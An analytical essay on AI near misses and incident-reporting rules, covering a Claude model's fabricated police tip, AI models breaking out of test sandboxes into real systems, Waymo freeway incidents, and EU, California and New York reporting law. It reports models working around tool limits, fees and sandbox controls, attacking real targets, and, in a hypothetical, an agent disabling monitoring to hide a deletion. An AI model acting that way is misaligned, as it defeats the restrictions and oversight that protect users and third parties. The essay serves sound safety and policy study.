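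In the earlier formula, the risk of disaster is a × q, where a is the chance that something goes wrong and q is the chance that this ends in disaster. The developer has halved a, but q has risen twentyfold. The old version's harmless attempts were evidence about the old q, which no longer applies. An engineer studying a sticking valve doesn't have this problem, because valves don't become more capable. Safeguards can also become less reassuring, since a skilled agent may get past a filter that stopped a clumsy one.

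Real incidents can be hard to classify as mild or as warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through recent tests of unreleased models that found several mistakes in how Anthropic had set up its sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain a model. Models had used the mistakes but had not compromised any outside system. Such an incident is fairly mild if the model came across an open connection and had no reason to use it for an attack, but it is a warning about the next model if the model looked for something to attack and failed to get in.

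To tell whether an agent gave up, was blocked by a filter or failed by chance, investigators need a record of what it tried and what stopped it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reports on AI agents include their tool use, their memory and the sequence of steps that led to the incident. The paper is mainly about attacks on agents, but the same record would help to make this distinction.

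### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on random webpages when it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

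The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them, the Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on October 9, along with other unintended actions. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around the limits of a tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic judged the cases to have had "minimal real-world impact" and to be much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year. It thought Claude had been producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone.

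The police saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems, but said this did not make the fabricated tip less serious. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after Claude sent it, on September 28, and told the police on October 7.

Journalists described the incident very differently on the day it was disclosed. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, wrote that "thankfully" the tip did not seem to have diverted police resources. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, put the anger in the headline and stressed that the police had heard nothing for months. Bonifacic's account is close to a resilient description, and Landymore's is close to a vulnerable one.

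Anthropic is probably right that this tip was minor. If a detective had read the vague, anonymous message, it would have wasted some time and little else, so it is hard to call this a near miss. The spam marking was a safeguard of sorts, but Anthropic had not arranged it, just as the manager in the mission case had not arranged the position of the sun.

The delay in noticing the tip worries me more than the tip itself, and the harmless outcome is no evidence of how serious that delay was. If Claude had accused a real person, Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to notice any sooner. The incident exposed weaknesses in both the model's behaviour and the company's monitoring, and a spam filter happened to compensate only for the first.

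Anthropic responded more strongly than its description of the harm would suggest. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also took some evaluations offline permanently or stopped running them. It began changing its training but acknowledged that training alone was not yet enough. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies whose websites Claude had used. Police officials met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

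Anthropic also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. That is reassuring about those cases, but engineers can usually build something to catch a problem they already know about. The tools would be more convincing if they caught misbehaviour that their designers had not seen.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, called the disclosure encouraging but said it underscored the need for independent verification. The police had to rely on Anthropic to tell them that an AI model had written the tip.

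### How Anthropic's view of the break-ins changed

The earlier break-ins caused harm, but they show how much a first interpretation can change. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and that it found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet.

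According to The Decoder, Anthropic first treated the three incidents as operational errors rather than alignment failures. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic argued that the models had reasonably assumed they were attacking a simulation. Axios instead wrote in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the incidents raised new questions about how AI companies secure their tests.

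By September, Anthropic was calling Claude's actions "misaligned", though it described the problem as narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. In Claude's favour, it had stuck to the exercises it was given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide what it did. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. The mistaken connection let Claude reach real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why Claude attacked them.

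In this kind of rerun, a developer restarts a model from the moment before it misbehaved, changes one detail and watches what it does. NASA had no equivalent test, because it could not launch Challenger again on a warm day to see whether the O-rings would hold. If the model misbehaves in 30 of 100 reruns, the original event was not a fluke. If it never misbehaves in 100 independent reruns, the true rate in those conditions is probably below 3%. However, a model may behave better if it detects that the rerun is a test, which weakens the method.

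Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in another set of connected test runs while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is much better evidence than the first search, although Claude might overlook the same things when reviewing a transcript that it overlooked when it acted.

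The danger can look tiny or alarming depending on which runs are counted. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted a much smaller set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

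These figures measure different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of them it may never have done so. AISI gave the model a hacking task and an open connection, so its figure better reflects what happens when a model has both. But with only 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%, and few ordinary users ask Claude to hack a network. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

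### Waymo and the closed freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars had 13 reported incidents involving freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs and into areas where crews were working.

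SFist (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, who wrote that his car accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. He added, "Genuinely thought we were about to die."

If Slade's account is accurate, his ride was closer to a near miss than the false tip was. He says the car drove through cones into an area where a worker could have been standing, then swerved around trucks. Avoiding the trucks took some skill, but whether a worker was there depended largely on luck. A car that stops safely just past a closure sign has made a much less dangerous mistake, and the total of 13 may include both kinds.

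Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update. It told Engadget that it had "identified an area of improvement" in how the cars handled freeway construction (*Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On July 29, it resumed freeway rides in Phoenix and said other cities would follow.

In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents that, according to the company, hurt nobody. Waymo could cite the lack of injuries as evidence of safety, but the state acted as if the incidents had exposed a danger.

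Even a very good overall safety record would be a poor guide to how safely robotaxis drive in construction zones, because so little driving happens there. Suppose 0.1% of human drivers' injury crashes happen in construction zones, and a robotaxi is 50 times as likely as a human driver to have an injury crash there. If it has 80% fewer injury crashes everywhere else, it will still have about 75% fewer overall. A state could therefore be right to keep robotaxis off freeways until they can recognise a closed lane, even if they are much safer than human drivers in general.

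It's also hard to tell how well the software update worked, because incident counts from before and after it mean little unless we know how many closures the cars passed in each period. If they passed three times as many afterwards, the update could have helped a lot even if the number of incidents didn't fall.

Waymo had commercial reasons to take the incidents seriously even if it thought the danger was small. The California State Assembly notes that Waymo was the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state, and that Cruise had lost its permits to deploy them and to test them without a human operator. In April 2026 the state also approved regulations that the California DMV (2026) described as strengthening safety requirements, oversight and enforcement.

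The responses to the two cases can be set side by side:

| | Claude's actions on websites | Waymo on freeways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of safety | Minimal impact; the tip went to spam | Nobody hurt, according to Waymo |
| Evidence of exposure | Claude worked around restrictions; 72 days to notice the tip | 13 incidents involving closed construction zones in two months |
| Who imposed the main restriction | Anthropic | Waymo in May, California in November |
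| What continued | Public use of Claude | Rides on city streets |

The company kept offering its main product in both cases, and it isn't obvious that it should have stopped. The restrictions applied to the setting where the trouble occurred, which makes sense if the fault is confined to that setting. This reasoning is weaker for Claude, because Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", its term for the model's tendency to work around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and the model could also do that in a customer's office.

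### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI shelved the model GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The company acted on a warning without waiting for an incident outside its tests.

This safeguard worked, as long as the tests were right about the model. Unlike in the other cases, OpenAI did not have to judge how bad the behaviour was from a harmless real-world outcome. It could decide before luck could affect the outcome, like a review board that meets before a launch.

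But other OpenAI models did cause trouble outside the company in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents took over a small German wiki and used it as a message board, which the company confirmed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI acted on GPT-6.1 Astra without an outside incident involving that model, but it might have been less strict if its other models had not caused any.

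Shelving one model is also a limited test of a company's caution, because we don't know what OpenAI would have done if shelving it had meant releasing nothing for a year.

### Will people act sooner, or get used to it?

Some people hope that harmless AI incidents will lead to action before a serious one, and the events of 2026 offer some support for this. OpenAI's break-in led Anthropic to search its own records, much as banks can learn from other banks' near-failures, and that search led to other searches. Anthropic then built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. People can use these blocked attempts to see how often a model tries something dangerous, without having to wait for it to succeed.

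The airline study also gives a reason to hope that AI incidents will be read as warnings when they look dangerous. People already recognize breaking into a company's server as a kind of harm, and the danger of a car driving through a construction site is even easier to see.

Other harmless incidents are much less dramatic. When Claude used a URL shortener to get around a limit on its fetch tool, it was probably hard to see what disaster could have followed. But Claude was finding a way past a restriction, just as it did when it got around a fee. If companies learn only from the dramatic cases, they will miss the trivial ones, which are likely to be more common and may be easier to study.

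The opposing expectation is that people will get used to these incidents, as managers at NASA got used to damaged O-rings. A company can start to judge each incident against the last. Anthropic introduced its October cases partly by saying that they were less severe than those of July and September. Such comparisons help a company set priorities, but it would be a bad sign if "less severe than July" became a reason to carry on, because almost any later incident could then be excused if July's had been bad enough. Mulloy used his "experience base" in much the same way before Challenger.

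The restrictions that Anthropic announced in October were not a sign of this. How it lifts them will be a better test. It has said internet access will return once its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. As with NASA's launch constraint, that condition will mean little if the people who want access restored can waive it themselves.

Competition could also gradually make people less cautious. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping". This could be sensible restraint, or a sign that the companies will accept regular incidents to keep up with competitors. The companies' actions by then were consistent with both readings.

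Waymo's freeway driving led to two restrictions in 2026, one by the company itself in May and one by the state in November. The state's intervention is the opposite of what simple habituation would predict, at least for the regulator. The two restrictions don't show that the first warning was enough, because the cars had returned to freeways in between.

A large number of harmless incidents could make people less attentive even if no one lowers a standard. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that staff have to sort through many automated alerts, and that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses like those in mature high-risk industries. They also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. If those people stopped reporting minor oddities, the monitors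 would have to improve to catch what they missed.

Both expectations may be right, but about different incidents or different years. A new kind of incident gets attention because it is new. A company might take the first false police tip very seriously and the fiftieth much less so, especially if the first 49 did no harm.

### Why a handful of cases can't settle it

Companies have more reason to publicize an incident they acted on than one they ignored, so public cases probably make their responses look better than they are. Suppose AI companies have 100 harmless incidents, act on 30 and ignore 70. If the public hears about 80% of the incidents that led to action and 10% of the rest, it will hear about 24 that led to action and 7 that did not. Companies would appear to act about three-quarters of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

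Some incidents become public against a company's wishes, or at least without its help. Bot Mutiny summarises a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google said the model had stopped each time. Outside testers can also find incidents, but they need access to the models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Financial Times revealed in September that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the institute that had reported the actions of Mythos 5 a month earlier. Whatever the reason, AISI can't test that model for incidents.

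The cases also have no comparison group. Anthropic might have suspended internet access without the false tip, because it had already found four break-ins. California might have barred Waymo's cars sooner if one had hit a worker. The responses don't show that the next incident is less likely, either. For example, Waymo's recall in the spring looked like a good response until the autumn.

All the AI incidents described here happened within 2026, whereas more than four years passed between the first eroded O-ring in flight and the loss of Challenger. Even if every company had responded well this year, it would be too early to tell whether in 2030 they will still cut off internet access over a tip that turns out to be false.

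## Do AI incident rules cover events that caused no harm?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act generally require companies to report an event only if it caused serious harm. The clearest exception is that the two US laws also require companies to report a model that deceives its own developer. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses.

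An event that a company doesn't have to report will probably never become known outside it. The Philadelphia police learned where their false tip came from only because Anthropic told them. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on news stories and submissions, so they miss events that only a company's engineers saw. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers can see most hazards before any harm occurs, but have the least incentive to report them. If agents from three companies made the same mistake and all three companies kept quiet, nobody would know it had happened more than once.

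### What the rules say

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. These definitions don't require anyone to report anything. The public AI Incident Database defines incidents more broadly, to include a "near harm event".

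The EU AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident", which means one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in medicine or hiring, report to national market surveillance authorities under Article 73, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models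 report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models.

A Code of Practice, which those model providers can sign, describes what a serious incident report should contain. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the report should include data on near misses that seem connected to the incident. Under the Code, a provider reports near misses only after a serious incident has happened.

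California's SB 53 requires the developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident". The California State Assembly lists four kinds:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
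- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur before anyone is harmed.

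New York's RAISE Act has the same four categories in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. (Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.)

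| Rule | Must harm have happened? | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD definitions | Yes for an incident, no for a hazard | Nobody has to | Nobody | No deadline |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, except possibly for breaches of rights | The system's provider | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
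| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Same | The model's provider | AI Office | Without undue delay; the Code says 2 days for critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | The frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | The frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

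Both US laws also set a 24-hour deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, according to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database. A near miss that falls outside the four categories therefore doesn't trigger the deadline, even if it nearly killed someone.

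### An AI agent deletes a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital has loaded its patients' records into a test version of a new records system, which will replace the live one on Monday. On Friday, an AI agent that is only supposed to remove duplicates deletes all the records in the test version. The automatic backups have been failing for a week, but an engineer happens to have made a copy that morning, and she restores the records from it. The switch goes ahead and every patient gets the right treatment. This is a near miss in the strict sense, because the hospital avoided harm mostly by luck.

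In the OECD's terms, the deletion is a hazard.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider probably wouldn't have to report the deletion, even if the agent counted as high-risk. Nobody was hurt, and the live system never stopped. The deletion did damage the hospital's data, but the copy made this harm temporary, and the Commission's draft guidance judges harm to property partly by its permanence, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The best argument for reporting is that deleting patients' records might breach data protection obligations. But Gomez and colleagues consider the category for breaches of rights hard to apply, because someone would first have to list all the relevant obligations and work out how a developer could detect a breach of each. The provider might also never hear about the deletion, since it happened at the hospital.

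California's law wouldn't cover it either. Nobody died, and the deletion didn't come close to causing 50 casualties. Lying to the hospital about the deletion wouldn't have qualified, because the law only counts an agent's deception of its developer. The hospital could use the state's reporting form, which is open to the public, but it would be asked to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

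An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering this kind of event. It included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the example of a model acting on its own in a way that no user requested, as the agent did. But critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and it would be hard to argue that an event involving one hospital's test records suggested the model could cause harm on that scale.

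Small changes to the story change the answers:

| What happens | EU AI Act, if the agent is high-risk | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The engineer restores the records | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| There is no copy, and the hospital loses the new records for good | Possibly, as serious harm to property | Not reportable |
| Nobody notices, and a patient dies from a drug that the missing record would have ruled out | Reportable within 10 days | Reportable if this counts as losing control of a frontier model |
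| The agent disables its developer's monitoring to hide the deletion, and the engineer restores the records | Probably not reportable | Possibly, as deception |

The agent does the same thing in the first three rows, but the provider's duty to report it depends on whether an engineer happened to make a copy and whether anyone noticed in time.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. A provider that first reports the agent after a patient has died is not giving an early warning, although lawmakers could reply that they are only deciding which events are worth a regulator's time, not judging the agent's behaviour, and that a death is easier to define than a narrow escape.

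### Have these rules had a real test?

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious than a lost set of test records, but regulators still had trouble classifying it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable in the EU, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company filed no formal report about a later security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to be reportable.

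Regulators can also investigate without a formal report. The AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. It could ask because it already knew about the break-ins, but it would not know to ask about the hospital.

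California's threshold may change. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

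There is almost no public evidence yet of what companies have reported. California's page for submitting reports, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of reports received. California will start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027, and New York in 2028. California had decided not to count the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, so if its first summary lists few incidents or none, readers could easily mistake 2026 for a quiet year.

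Other countries are not obviously further ahead. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### More events and an earlier warning

The main argument for reporting near misses is that there are more of them, so a regulator can spot a change sooner. Suppose AI agents wrongly delete hospital records 1,000 times a year, and 10 of those deletions harm a patient. Then an update doubles the rate. These are the reports a regulator should expect in the following month:

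| What companies report | Without the update | With the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only deletions that harm a patient | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| All deletions | 83 | 167 |

A regulator who hears only about harmful deletions can't tell much from this, because two or more would occur in about one month in five even if nothing had changed. With reports of every deletion, the regulator would see the jump at once, as long as companies hadn't also become more willing to report.

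Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten real incidents. A "closely averted incident" meets their near-miss criterion if it revealed a way of failing that could affect other systems or countries. One case involving Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, met this criterion. Security researchers had got into the platform's exposed database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was limited, but an attacker could have done far more, so the case warranted an alert under the criteria, not a full response. By the same reasoning, the hospital's deletion would warrant an alert if other hospitals used the same agent.

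The criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That seems right, though it means a real AI near miss could be excluded because the evidence came late.

Ten incidents are enough to illustrate the criteria but too few to show how well they work. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the incidents and made the judgements themselves, and they acknowledge that other people might judge some cases differently. All ten incidents were also notable enough for someone to have documented them. To learn how many pointless alerts the criteria would produce, researchers would have to apply them to a few hundred ordinary faults from a company's own logs.

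### Would regulators drown in reports?

If an office gave every near miss the same priority as a death, it might overlook many of the cases that caused harm. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports of deleted records, ten of which involve harm to a patient, and can investigate 100 cases a year. If it chose cases at random, it would expect to investigate only one of those ten.

A sensible office would not choose cases that way. It could investigate all the harmful cases and a sample of the rest, and only count the others. It could also treat 1,000 deletions by the same agent as one problem. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea for their criteria. SB 53 has no provision for combining incidents.

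Near misses are harder to define, and Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a near miss and an incident as an open problem. If the hospital's automatic backups had been working, one company might call the deletion a near miss and another a routine fault. The first company would then report more near misses and look more dangerous.

Rules that depend on harm have vague boundaries too. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions how anyone could apply the threshold of "serious" uniformly. Regulators could avoid much of the problem by listing specific events instead of defining a near miss in general. For a few diseases, including smallpox, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case without waiting to see how many people fall ill. A list for AI might include any case in which an agent deletes more than 10,000 people's records without permission, even if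 someone restores them.

Such a list would miss new kinds of failure, so regulators would have to keep revising it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends ways of adapting thresholds over time for similar reasons. A voluntary reporting channel could cover whatever the list leaves out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, drawing on nine case studies of safety-critical industries.

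### Reports as evidence in court

Reporting a near miss may give someone a reason to sue the company. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

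OpenAI would have struggled to keep that break-in quiet, because another company was the victim. A company whose agent nearly caused a disaster can often keep it quiet, so fear of a lawsuit will likely suppress near-miss reports even more than reports of harm.

SB 53 only partly protects companies that report incidents. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the attorney general can pass them to other agencies, and the section on reporting offers no immunity. Lawmakers could try giving AI companies that promptly report a near miss limited immunity, similar to what pilots get. A state could still sue over harm, or over a fault that the company had reported and then failed to fix. Without such protection, a legal duty to report near misses may mostly discourage companies from recording them.

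Near-miss reports can also be dangerous. Some of the 23 experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried that reports could leak sensitive data or that attackers might target the reporting system. A full report from the hospital could contain patients' details and a working method for wiping another hospital's records. An office that collects such reports needs to limit who can read them, and should probably wait for a fix before sharing the details.

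### Could the reports make officials complacent?

An official who reads 990 reports that end with "no patient harmed" could reasonably start to find deleted records less alarming. The hurricane experiments suggest the same effect, but no one seems to have tested it on regulators, who, unlike the participants, read about many events and aren't deciding whether to leave their own homes.

It might help if the form included questions about what prevented the harm and whether the same thing would prevent it next time. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't include those two questions. In the hospital's case, the answers would be "a copy that an engineer happened to make" and "probably not". An official who read only that the hospital had restored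 its records from a backup would not learn the most worrying fact, that the automatic backups had failed.
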